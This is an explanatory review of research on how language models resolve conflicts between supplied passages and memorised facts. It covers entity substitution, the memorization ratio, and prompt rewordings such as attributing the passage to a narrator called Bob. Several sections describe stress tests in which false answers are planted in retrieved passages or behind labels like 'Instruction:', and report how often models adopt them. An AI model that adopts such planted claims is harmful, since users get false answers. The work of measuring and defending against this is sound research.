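# Prompt reformulations that increase language models' reliance on supplied passages

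## When a passage contradicts what a model has memorised

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of documents. As a by-product, the weights end up storing many facts about the world. For example, a trained model will very probably continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", even when no reference text is supplied. Researchers call these stored facts parametric knowledge, or the model's memory.

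An answer can also come from the prompt. Users often paste in a document and ask about it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Text provided in either way is the supplied passage, which papers also call the context. The passage usually agrees with what the model learned in training. When the two contradict each other, there is a context–memory conflict.

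Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*. They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, with a passage naming Elon Musk as owner and CEO of Twitter, followed directly by a question asking who Twitter's CEO was. The model instead answered Jack Dorsey. Its training text came from before the last quarter of 2021, when Dorsey still ran the company.

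A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation, so when a passage contradicts what the model has memorised, both the memorised answer and the passage's answer receive some probability. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured these probabilities in 31 openly available models, using prompts that state a falsehood such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. They also recorded the most probable answer at each layer of the network and found that a clear gap between the remembered and the stated city appears only in the second half of the layers.

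Wording alone can determine whether a model repeats a false statement in its prompt or gives the answer it memorised. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this with false statements about countries' capitals. When the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words with another country's name, it did so in 95.0% of cases. The model's weights and the false statement were the same both times. The models received raw text, without the chat formatting that an assistant normally receives, so the difference may not be as large in everyday use.

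### Building a conflict by entity substitution

When a passage agrees with what a model has memorised, a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model used. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) criticises ordinary accuracy scores on these grounds, because a model that read the supplied text gets the same mark as one that ignored it and happened to be right. When the passage contradicts the model's memory, the two sources give different answers, so the model's answer can show which one it used.

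Researchers usually create conflicts in bulk by entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their procedure starts with a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. Software first checks that the answer is a named entity of one of five types: a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location. It then draws a replacement *a′* of the same type from the other answers in the dataset and substitutes it for every occurrence of *a*, producing a new passage *c′*. For example, one passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The altered passage replaces Germany with Taiwan, so a model that follows it would answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

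Longpre and colleagues graded samples of 80 to 100 passages by hand and judged 84% of those with same-type swaps grammatical, against 98% of the unedited passages. A reader asked to highlight the answer picked the substitute in 82% of the edited passages and the original answer in 91% of the unedited ones. A model that occasionally misses the substitute is therefore not necessarily relying on memory. Swaps can also produce implausible passages, such as one about a war with Taiwan in 1917, which is why some later studies look for natural conflicts, the ones that already exist in real documents.

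A conflict also requires the model to have memorised an answer. A model that had never learned who ran Twitter would read the passage, answer Elon Musk, and get credit for overcoming a memory it did not have. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could name none of the authors in their set of book questions when no conflicting statement was present. These models also almost never named these authors when there was a conflicting statement, but this was because they did not know the answers, not because they read carefully.

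Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the tested model answers correctly without a passage, so each model had a different test set. For four OpenAI models of increasing size, the filter left 121, 132, 756 and 2,773 questions. The larger models generally switched to the passage's answer more readily on these filtered sets, but on the unfiltered set they repeated memorised answers more often because they had memorised more answers.

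Longpre and colleagues filtered questions differently, keeping those that a model had answered correctly with the *original* passage in view. This is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the answer, since it might have copied it from the passage. Their main models had, however, been trained further on one of the question sets, which gave them a chance to memorise its answers. On questions from that training set, memorised answers made up 29.5% of answers that matched either the original or the substitute, compared with 1.5% on questions whose answers never occurred in training.

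More recent studies sort items instead of discarding them. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked each model every question once without a passage and labelled the item as known if the model answered correctly. Out of 1,825 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. One correct answer is a fairly generous standard of knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, also required the model to give the same answer under every rewording of the question and to reject the contradicting alternative.

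### The memorization ratio and exact match

Once the conflicts exist, the experimenter counts. Let *p_o* be the share of outputs that contain the original, memorised answer, and *p_s* the share that contain the substitute. Longpre and colleagues defined the memorization ratio as

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The ratio ranges from 0, when the model never gives its memorised answer, to 1, when it never gives the passage's answer. Zhou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 with a plain prompt, the passage followed by the question, and found that it gave the memorised answer in 32.1% of cases and the passage's substitute answer in 59.0%. The ratio is 32.1 / (32.1 + 59.0), or 35.2%.

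The denominator is 91.1 rather than 100 because the ratio excludes outputs that contained neither answer, which made up at least 8.9% of the total. This exclusion hardly matters here, but it can make a useless model score well. A model that gave the substitute answer 9% of the time, the memorised answer 1% of the time and nonsense the other 90% would have a ratio of 10%, far better than 35.2%.

Something milder happened in the 2021 experiments. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that can only answer by marking a stretch of the passage, so it has almost no way to produce a memorised name that has been removed. As expected, its memorization ratio was close to zero. Yet it marked something other than the substitute in at least 15% of cases, and in 27% on a set of news questions unlike its training data, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before the swap.

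Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers from the generative model, which writes its answers freely, all from same-type swaps. In 47.5% of them, the model had made up something found in neither source. For example, one edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model, asked for the meaning, replied "the oiled bird". Another 17.5% were unrelated bits of the passage, and 12.5% were different answers that the passage also supported. The remaining fifth were wrongly counted as other answers because the scoring rule required an exact match. They were the original or the substitute in a slightly different form, such as "Amsterdam" where the passage had "New Amsterdam".

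Exact match counts an output as correct only if the whole output equals the expected answer, after some tidying of punctuation and small words. If the expected answer is "Elon Musk", it rejects "The CEO of Twitter is Elon Musk", even though that answer is right. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in *p_o* and *p_s*, which only require the answer to appear somewhere in the output, but they also reported exact match. Under the plain prompt, 59.0% of outputs contained the substitute, but only 6.2% matched it exactly.

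The exact-match score of 6.2% reflects wordy answers, not a failure to use the passage. On unedited passages, where nothing conflicts, 92.1% of the outputs contained the right answer but only 11.1% matched it exactly. A new prompt can therefore raise exact match a long way just by making answers shorter, without changing which source they come from. *p_o* and *p_s*, preferably both and not only their ratio, better show whether answers come from the passage or from memory, though an output like "Elon Musk, who replaced Jack Dorsey" would count towards both.

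### Following the passage and being right

All of this assumes that the model should follow the passage rather than its memory. In the Twitter example it should, because the passage is newer and following it gives the better answer. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) studies such cases with a test set drawn from the Wikidata database that includes both recently updated and stable facts. In the Taiwan example, however, the passage's answer, "Taiwan", is false, so a model that follows the passage answers incorrectly.

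Studies accordingly score one of two things. One is context faithfulness, which means answering according to the supplied passage, whether or not it is true, and abstaining when it holds no answer. This is the natural standard for reading comprehension, where the question is about the text, and for information extraction, where software should record what a document states and leave someone else to judge whether it is true. The standard can be strict. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage that said only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and asked whether he was the founder of Microsoft. The model answered yes, which is an error by this standard because nothing in the passage supports it. The expected answer was "I don't know".

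An answer is factually correct if it agrees with the world. This measure suits retrieval systems, whose search step may return mistaken or planted pages. Lai and Huang score it by attaching three passages to each question: one that supports the true answer, one that supports a planted false answer, and one that doesn't settle the question. They treat the true answer as correct even when the prompt tells the model to prioritise the passage. Repeating the planted claim counts as a failure, which they call false-answer adoption, but it would count as a success in an experiment on context faithfulness.

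Which model ranks higher can depend on whether the standard is correctness or faithfulness to the passage. With a prompt that let models use both the passage and their memory and asked for whichever answer they believed, GPT-4.1-Mini repeated the planted answer for 82.1% of the false passages about older events, and o4-mini for 33.9%. Someone worried about bad search results would prefer o4-mini. Someone who needs a model that sticks to the document might prefer GPT-4.1-Mini, but couldn't safely rely on this result, because the prompt never asked the models to do that. A model that ignored every passage would also get nearly all the questions about events after its training wrong, since the models Lai and Huang tested answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of such questions without a passage.

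Current models don't reliably ignore their memory when told to use only the passage, or ignore the passage when told to use only memory. Sun and colleagues put the same contradictions into tasks that call for different sources. When they told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with one that matched its memory. When they told it to rely only on memory, accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. In the memory task, the correct answer was the one the model had memorised, which was not necessarily true.

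Whether an answer should be judged against the passage or against the facts depends on what the user wants. *When Context Misleads* (2026) scores answers against the passage when the user has asked the model to follow it, and against the facts when the user wants the truth. A lower memorization ratio is an improvement in the first case, but in the second it is an improvement only if the passage is true. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume a reliable passage.

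Researchers have tried four main kinds of rewording to bring a model's answers closer to the passage. The first, which was the main proposal of the 2023 experiments, presents the passage as a narrator's words and asks for the answer in that narrator's opinion. The second puts solved examples before the question, with passages that state false facts and answers that follow them. The third warns that the passage may contradict the model's knowledge, or states which source to follow if it does. The fourth asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. None of them changes the model's weights or its decoding, the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Further training on substituted passages reduced the 29.5% ratio reported by Longpre and colleagues to 2.6%, but unlike rewording, it requires access to the weights and the means to retrain them.

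## Presenting the passage as a narrator's opinion

A user applying the narrator wording that Zhou and colleagues proposed to the Twitter example would tell the model that Bob said Elon Musk is the owner and CEO of Twitter, and then ask who the CEO of Twitter is in Bob's opinion.

The evidence for this wording is old for this field. Zhou and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in March 2023 and published it that December in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They tested text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model described above, and Llama-2-7B-chat, a small Meta model with seven billion parameters. Both models have long been superseded. Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the experiments on text-davinci-003, which the company shut down on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The page also lists September 28, 2026, as the scheduled shutdown date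 for the recommended replacement.

Newer models also need less help to follow a document. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that eight of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, followed a document in 95.0% to 99.0% of cases when given a plain instruction to answer only from it. Researchers still use the narrator wording as a baseline, as in *FaithfulRAG* (2025), which proposes a different way to make retrieval systems follow their documents.

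### Five templates for one question

One example in the 2023 paper is a passage about the Super Bowl halftime show. Entity substitution changed the performer from Lady Gaga to Bosco.

Zhou and colleagues put passages like this one into five templates. Each template gives the passage, then the question after the letter Q, then the letter A, after which the model writes its answer. The table shows how the templates differ, with the passage and question shortened.

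| Template | Opening line | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Bosco performed the halftime show. | Who performed the halftime show? |
| Attributed | None | Bosco performed the halftime show. | Who performed the halftime show based on the given text? |
| Instruction-based | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. | Bosco performed the halftime show. | Who performed the halftime show? |
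| Opinion-based | None | Bob said "Bosco performed the halftime show." | Who performed the halftime show in Bob's opinion? |
| Combined | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. | Bob said "Bosco performed the halftime show." | Who performed the halftime show in Bob's opinion? |

The combined template uses both the instruction and the narrator wording but leaves out "based on the given text", so the experiments don't show what that phrase would add to a prompt that has Bob as the narrator. None of the templates tells the model that the passage may contradict its knowledge, or which to follow if it does. They also don't ask for a short answer, which matters for one of the scores below.

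In the code that Zhou and colleagues released, the opinion-based template deletes any double quotation marks inside the passage, presumably so that a quotation within it doesn't seem to end Bob's statement early. The attributed template has a typo in the script for conflict questions, "based on the given tex". If the published results came from this script, the attributed prompt was tested with the typo. This probably made little difference, but the attributed prompt is the most important comparison for the narrator wording.

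### Why a narrator might help

Zhou and colleagues expected the narrator wording to work because a question about someone's opinion demands more attention to the passage. A model can answer "Who performed the halftime show?" from memory, but it has to use the passage to say what Bob thinks. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments count the answers given under each template and don't measure how much the model draws on the passage internally.

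At least two other explanations fit the counts. One is that any phrase pointing back to the passage would help, whether or not it mentions a person. The attributed prompt partly tests this, since "based on the given text" points to the passage without mentioning a narrator.

The other explanation is that adding a narrator changes the question. Suppose someone watched Lady Gaga perform, then read Bob's claim that the performer was Bosco. This person would answer "Lady Gaga" if asked who performed, but "Bosco" if asked who performed in Bob's opinion, without believing Bob. The opinion-based prompt removes much of the conflict because its literal question has the same answer whether the passage is true or false. A model could do well on it while remaining just as unwilling to accept a false passage.

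Software that extracts what a document states needs the answer "Bosco", whether the model trusts the document or is only reporting Bob's view. The distinction matters more to someone who wants the model to reason from an updated fact, because reporting what Bob thinks about Twitter's CEO is not the same as using the new CEO's name in a later step. The 2023 experiments test only whether the model can report Bob's view.

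The opinion-based template both attributes the passage to Bob and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the question. None of the five templates makes only one of these changes, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

### Results on Natural Questions

The main test used Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, paired with passages from Wikipedia. The test for text-davinci-003 covered 2,773 known questions, each with a substituted passage. The results below are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples. Lower ratios mean the model followed the passage more often.

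| Template | Memorization ratio of text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base | 35.2% |
| Attributed | 16.6% |
| Instruction-based | 17.7% |
| Opinion-based | 11.0% |
| Combined | 9.1% |

The combined template cut the ratio the most, by 26.1 points, or about three quarters of its original value. But just adding "based on the given text" to the question cut it by 18.6 points, 71% as much. This attributed prompt needs no narrator and leaves the passage unchanged, so most of the gain comes from directing the model to the passage.

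Adding the narrator still lowered the ratio, from 16.6% with the attributed prompt to 11.0% with the opinion-based prompt, which removes about a third of the remaining memorised answers. That reduction is worthwhile if a mistake would be serious, but it is much smaller than the comparison of 35.2% with 9.1% suggests, because that difference includes the reduction a simpler phrase would also have achieved.

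The gains from the instruction and the narrator overlap. On its own, the instruction halved the ratio, from 35.2% to 17.7%. Added to the narrator wording, it lowered the ratio from 11.0% to 9.1%, a reduction of only about a sixth. If each change had removed the same proportion of memorised answers regardless of the other, the combined ratio would have been

35.2% × (17.7 / 35.2) × (11.0 / 35.2) ≈ 5.5%

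The observed rate is well above this. Even under the best template, 9.1% of the answers that matched either source came from memory. The two changes probably correct the answers to many of the same questions, while neither corrects a smaller group of strongly memorised answers.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Each ratio is calculated from roughly 2,500 answers, so its standard error is a little under one percentage point. The attributed and instruction-based prompts are 1.1 points apart, so neither is clearly better. The 1.9-point gap between the opinion-based and combined prompts is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not decisive. The opinion-based prompt's 5.6-point advantage over the attributed prompt is far too large to be sampling noise.

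Sampling noise here comes from both the choice of questions and the model's own randomness. Zhou and colleagues' released code doesn't set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, so OpenAI's default applied and the model sampled each answer from its probabilities. The script draws only one answer per question. If the model was equally likely to answer Bosco or Lady Gaga, the question counts fully for whichever name came up.

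Part of the difference between the templates could come from their particular wording, because the experiments compare only one attributing phrase, one instruction and one narrator, called Bob. Testing more questions wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. A better phrase than "based on the given text" might close some of the gap, and a different narrator sentence might also change it.

### Why exact match gives a different order

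The opinion-based prompt had a lower memorization ratio than the attributed prompt, but it produced fewer outputs that exactly matched the expected answer (24.9% versus 29.6%). The base prompt's exact-match rate was 6.2%.

Exact match penalizes wordy answers, which helps explain this. For the Super Bowl question, "In Bob's opinion, Bosco performed the halftime show" counts as the passage's answer in the memorization ratio but fails exact match.

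A question that ends in "in Bob's opinion" plausibly invites a longer answer, such as a full sentence about Bob. This would explain how the opinion-based prompt could draw more answers from the passage but produce fewer exact matches, though the totals alone can't confirm it. The exact-match score matters to a developer whose program copies the output straight into a database field, where a full sentence would be a nuisance. That developer could use the attributed prompt, or keep the narrator and ask for only the name, a variant not among the five templates.

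### A second model, a second task and smaller models

The effect was also large on Llama-2-7B-chat. Its memorization ratio on Natural Questions fell by about two thirds, from 44.6% with the base template to 15.1% with the combined one, close to the three-quarters reduction for text-davinci-003. The two models came from different companies and differed greatly in capability, so the result isn't specific to one OpenAI model. Llama-2 had the higher memorization ratio under both templates.

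The result was much weaker for relation extraction, in which the model reads a sentence that mentions two names and chooses the relation between them, such as employer or place of birth. Memory can interfere here too, since a model that has memorised Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft might choose "founder" for a sentence that describes him only as a shareholder. The ratio for text-davinci-003 fell from 22.5% to 15.9%, a relative drop of 29%.

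The gain was smaller partly because the model began with a lower ratio than on Natural Questions, which left less room for improvement. The starting ratio can't be the whole explanation, because the proportional reduction was also less than half as large. The narrator may also matter less on this task, because asking how a sentence relates two names already directs the model to the sentence, whereas a question about the Super Bowl makes sense without a passage. Whatever the reason, a gain measured on one task is a poor estimate of the gain on another, even with the same model and narrator.

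Zhou and colleagues also ran the templates on three smaller OpenAI models, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001. The combined template improved on the base template at every size, both on the filtered sets of known questions and on the full set.

These results are weak evidence of how the benefit changes with model size. The two smallest models had only 121 and 132 known questions. With 121 questions, a ratio near 35% has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so a moderate difference between templates could be chance. The three small models were also first versions, as their names indicate, while text-davinci-003 was a third version trained in a different way, so a trend across the four could reflect training as much as size.

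### When passage and memory agree

In ordinary use, most passages don't contradict what the model knows, so a rewording that helps with conflicts shouldn't make the model worse at everything else. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeating the same known questions with the original passages, so that the Super Bowl passage named Lady Gaga again. The opinion-based prompts gave results similar to or better than those of the base prompt.

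The odd phrasing doesn't seem to confuse the model or stop it from finding an answer in the text. But the test was easy, because the model had already answered every one of these questions correctly without a passage. The passage contained the same answer, so the model could answer from memory or from the passage. There was also little room for improvement, since 92.1% of outputs with the base prompt already contained the right answer.

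The test also can't detect the method's most obvious risk, that the model will repeat false passages more often. If a passage is wrong about who performed at the Super Bowl, a user who wants the true answer is worse off when the prompt attributes the passage to Bob.

### Questions that the passage doesn't answer

Context faithfulness also requires a model to abstain when the passage doesn't contain the answer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues used 113 items from RealTime QA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Each item had a passage and a list of answers, with an added "I don't know" option that was correct when the passage didn't settle the question.

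The model didn't write its own answer in this test. The released code attaches each option in turn to the end of the prompt and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens, the pieces of words that it processes. For an option *o* made up of tokens *o₁* to *oₙ*, the score is

score(*o*) = Σ log P(*oₜ* | prompt, *o₁* … *oₜ₋₁*)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Longer options tend to score lower because they have more terms, each zero or negative. This affects every template in the same way, because the options don't change, but the absolute accuracy depends partly on how the options are phrased.

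On the 49 unanswerable questions, text-davinci-003 correctly chose "I don't know" 15 times (30.6%) with the base prompt and 43 times (87.8%) with the narrator wording. Even with so few questions, this difference is too large to put down to chance. It is the biggest improvement in the zero-shot results, larger in percentage points than the drop in memorization ratio on Natural Questions.

The instruction line probably contributed little to this. In the abstention script, it differs from the one in the table above and tells the model to answer "based on the provided input-output pairs", but the zero-shot prompt contained no such pairs. The line also doesn't mention the passage or the possibility of abstaining.

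The narrator's effect is easier to explain, though the explanation has a gap. If Bob said only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, his statement doesn't show whether he thinks Gates founded Microsoft, so "I don't know" is a reasonable answer. But a person could equally reason that Bob probably knows who founded Microsoft, since nearly everyone does. The scoring counts only "I don't know" as correct. The high score suggests that text-davinci-003 usually answered as if Bob held only the opinions he stated.

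Including "I don't know" among the options makes abstaining easier than in free text, where the model would have to produce that reply itself. The 87.8% figure is therefore an estimate of how often the model recognises a missing answer when the prompt offers a way to say so. It doesn't show that the narrator wording would make a model say unprompted that it doesn't know in a normal conversation.

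Accuracy on unanswerable questions also needs to be read together with accuracy on answerable ones, where the passage contains the answer, since a model that always chose "I don't know" would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. Llama-2 showed signs of this problem when its prompt also contained solved examples. The narrator wording then lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 56.5% to 43.5%.

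The 13-point drop amounts to roughly eight of only about 64 answerable questions. Each of the two percentages has a standard error of about six points, so the drop could be due to chance. It is still a reason to test both answerable and unanswerable questions before adopting the wording. In a system that searches company documents, for example, a model that replies "I don't know" when the document contains the answer has wasted a successful search, and a lower rate of unsupported answers may not make up for that.

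## What attribution to a speaker does when the question stays factual

The opinion-based prompt adds "Bob said" to the passage and "in Bob's opinion" to the question. Several 2026 studies make only the first change. They attribute a false claim to a person or other source, then ask a plain factual question, which helps test whether "Bob said" is what makes a model follow a passage. Attribution tends to make models follow the claim more when the source sounds official, but it has little effect, or even makes them follow it less, when the claim is presented as an ordinary person's belief.

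### Nineteen ways of stating the same falsehood

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They took about 3,460 facts from PopQA, a Wikidata-based question set, and replaced each true answer with a false one of the same kind. They then worded each falsehood in 19 ways, producing about 66,000 statements. The wordings differ in grammatical form, the source of the claim, how certain the speaker sounds, or tone.

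Each statement comes before a yes/no question. For example, after "My brother believes the capital of France is London", the model has to answer whether Paris is the capital of France and, in a separate prompt with the same statement, whether London is. A model follows the statement if it answers no to Paris and yes to London, and follows its memory if it does the reverse. Using both questions guards against a general tendency to answer no, which Du and colleagues observed. They also kept only known items, for which the model had answered both questions correctly without the statement.

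Their context-following rate is one minus the memorization ratio. Both exclude answers that fit neither source, such as yes to both cities.

Du and colleagues tested 18 Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. To find the most persuasive of the 19 wordings, Du and colleagues ranked them for each model, averaged the ranks across models and compared each average with the results of 1,000 random shuffles.

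The significant wordings differ between the version in the proceedings of ACL, a language processing conference, and a revision from the same month. In the revision, Du and colleagues used ten sentence templates for each wording and excluded two models from the analysis because they had learned too few of the facts.

| Wording | Example | Proceedings | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Remember that London is the capital of France. | More persuasive | More persuasive |
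| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that it's London! | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Authority | According to the World Factbook, it's London. | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Formal tone | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | More persuasive in a figure caption only | More persuasive |
| Child-directed | Where does the French king live? That's right, in London! | Not named | More persuasive |
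| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | Not named | More persuasive |
| Weak claim | The capital of France might be London. | Less persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Belief report | My brother believes it's London. | Less persuasive in a figure caption only | Less persuasive |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't Germany's capital, London would be France's. | Not named | Less persuasive |
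| Question | Isn't London the capital of France? | Not named | Less persuasive |

The other nine wordings, including the plain statement and "definitely", are not on either list.

Belief reports are the wording closest to "Bob said", but the evidence that they persuade less is weaker than the evidence for "might be". The results text in the proceedings version lists only weak claims as significantly less persuasive, although the caption of the summary figure also describes belief reports as ineffective. The revised text does list belief reports as significantly less persuasive.

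The choice of speakers may explain part of that change. In the proceedings version, the believers included "my professor" and the US president, and the supposed authorities included "a random guy on the street". In the revision, the believers were people like a neighbour or a dentist, and the authorities were bodies like the British Library and the United Nations. The revised comparison combines the word "believes" with a speaker who has no special standing on the subject, so the results can't show which of the two makes the claim less persuasive.

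This experiment is also limited evidence about the narrator wording, for two reasons. First, Zhou and colleagues wrote that Bob *said* something, which is not quite the same as reporting that he believes it. "I've heard that", which also passes on someone else's claim, was not significantly better or worse in either version. Second, the ranking test compares each wording with a random order of all 19, so a significant result for belief reports means that they persuade less than a typical wording. It doesn't show whether they persuade less than the plain statement, or by how much.

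In the less persuasive wordings, the speaker doesn't vouch for the claim, saying only that London might be the capital, for example, or that their brother thinks so. A model that gives such a claim less weight is treating it much as a careful listener would. Someone who says "suppose London is the capital" doesn't vouch for the claim either, yet suppositions persuaded more than average in the revision. This is plausibly because "suppose" is an instruction to answer as if the claim were true, which in effect changes the question that follows.

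Model size and training also affected the results. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed the false statements less often. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate at every size, except, according to the revision, with wordings that vary the source of the claim. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found instead that larger models generally switched to the passage more readily. Their experiment used whole passages and some very weak models, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

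Instruction-tuned models were mostly less likely than base models to follow a false statement in the context. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version had a context-following rate 10.6 points higher than its base version in the proceedings and 18.1 points higher in the revision. Du and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards attention to instructions and examples in the prompt, but that would seem to increase context-following, not reduce it.

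### Labels, documents and users

A source can also be a one-word label. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested labels on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Before each question, they placed a sentence stating that a particular wrong option was the answer. Only the label in front of that sentence changed, for example from "Reference:" to "Example:".

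GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly with no planted claim. Its false-answer adoption depended heavily on the label.

| Label before the false claim | False-answer adoption by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Instruction: | 95.6% |
| Reference: | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| Evidence: | 71.6% |
| Example: | 11.4% |

Calling the claim a reference raised adoption by about 8 points compared with no label, and calling it evidence made almost no difference. Labeling it "Example:" cut adoption by 61 points. This makes sense, because an example needn't be about the question. The same label also had the lowest adoption in the three other models that Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

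The label with the highest adoption on Llama-3-8B was the made-up word "Zorple:", at 88.4%, so authority does not explain the whole ranking. That model also answered only 29.4% of the questions correctly without the planted claim, so in most cases it had no correct memory to override.

Labels also had much less effect when the claim looked more like a document. When Zhu and colleagues put the false answer inside a short background passage, GPT-5.5 adopted it in 39.4% of cases under "Reference:", 29.8% with no label and 23.2% under "Example:". The gap between the two labels fell from about 69 points to 16. The conflicting texts in the 2023 experiments were Wikipedia passages, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide to the effect of a few words of attribution there.

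Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared claims from users with claims from documents, two sources that many applications combine. They put claims such as "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is bank, documents say" before two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about everyday knowledge and one about arithmetic. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on both.

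For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, a correct claim was estimated to multiply the odds of a correct answer by 7.88 if it came from the user and by 10.53 if it came from a document. The user's influence was about 0.75 times that of the document. This ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set and averaged 0.895, so most models gave more weight to documents, though usually not much more.

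Models also favoured documents over users when the claims were false. They kept a correct answer about 41% of the time when a user contradicted it with a false claim, and about 31% of the time when a document did. Training base models to be assistants strengthened this preference. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 after this training, so the models went from favouring users to favouring documents.

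Hedged wording in the user's claims is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Du and colleagues found that models discount hedged claims, and on the everyday questions the user "assumes" or "supposes" while documents "state" and "note". But on the arithmetic questions, users mostly made firmer claims, such as that they had calculated or determined the answer, and the average ratio was almost the same (0.84, against 0.85 on the everyday questions).

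These averages come from the bare claims. When Li and colleagues put the claim in a fuller sentence that repeated details from the question, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.99, so it hardly mattered whether the user or a document had made the claim. Attribution also mattered less in the experiment with labels when the claim had more context.

These results suggest that attributing a passage to an ordinary person is a poor way to make a model accept it as fact. In Li and colleagues' study, the user wording, which resembles "Bob said" more than the document wording does, had the weaker effect in most cases. A label like "Reference:" is safer, but it was only modestly better than no label.

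### When the question is about the speaker

"Bob said" can still be useful in the opinion-based prompt, because the question there is what Bob thinks. Attribution can weaken a passage as evidence about the world while making it the only source on the speaker's view.

Models sometimes confuse whether a speaker believes a claim with whether the claim is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. One task has the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The answer is yes whether *p* is true or false, since the user has just said so. When *p* was false, the models confirmed that the user believed it 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the false belief was someone else's.

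Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for the journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true first-person beliefs to 64.4% on false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Bob is a third person, so the higher of the two rates in the 2024 study, 80.7%, is the relevant one for the narrator wording. A prompt that presented the passage as the user's own belief might do considerably worse. Even the higher rate means errors in almost a fifth of cases, although the prompt states the person's belief outright. Similar errors might account for some of the memorised answers that remained under the opinion-based prompt, where the ratio was still 11.0%. The model may have answered the factual question despite the words "in Bob's opinion".

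Nguyen and Salim (2026) studied this kind of mistake in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten openly available models 500 true and 500 false claims from KaBLE, with 18 different expressions in place of "I believe". On average, the models were 28 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I believe" and 49 points more accurate with "I am certain", but 14 points less accurate with "I seriously doubt". A model that checks the claim instead of reporting the user's attitude would produce this pattern, since it would agree with doubts about false claims and object to certainty about them.

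The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 samples of reasoning by strategy, and checked a smaller set by hand. On false claims, the models answered correctly in 25.1% of the samples where they fact-checked the claim and in 75.8% of the rest. This correlation doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, because some prompts may both lead models to fact-check and be harder to answer.

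Nguyen and Salim provide stronger evidence. They added one sentence of instructions to the prompt and measured accuracy on false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain".

| Added sentence | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check facts first | 37.2% |
| The model may or may not check facts | 56.8% |
| The model's job is not to check facts | 80.7% |

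All three added sentences also remind the model that the question is about the user's stated belief. That reminder can't be the main reason for the improvement, because accuracy fell when the same sentence required fact-checking. The models could usually report the belief, but they often answered a different question unless the prompt ruled that question out. This suggests adding a short instruction to the narrator wording, saying that the model's job is to report Bob's view, not to check it. Nguyen and Salim tested only first-person beliefs, so the gain may be smaller with a third person, where models start from a higher rate.

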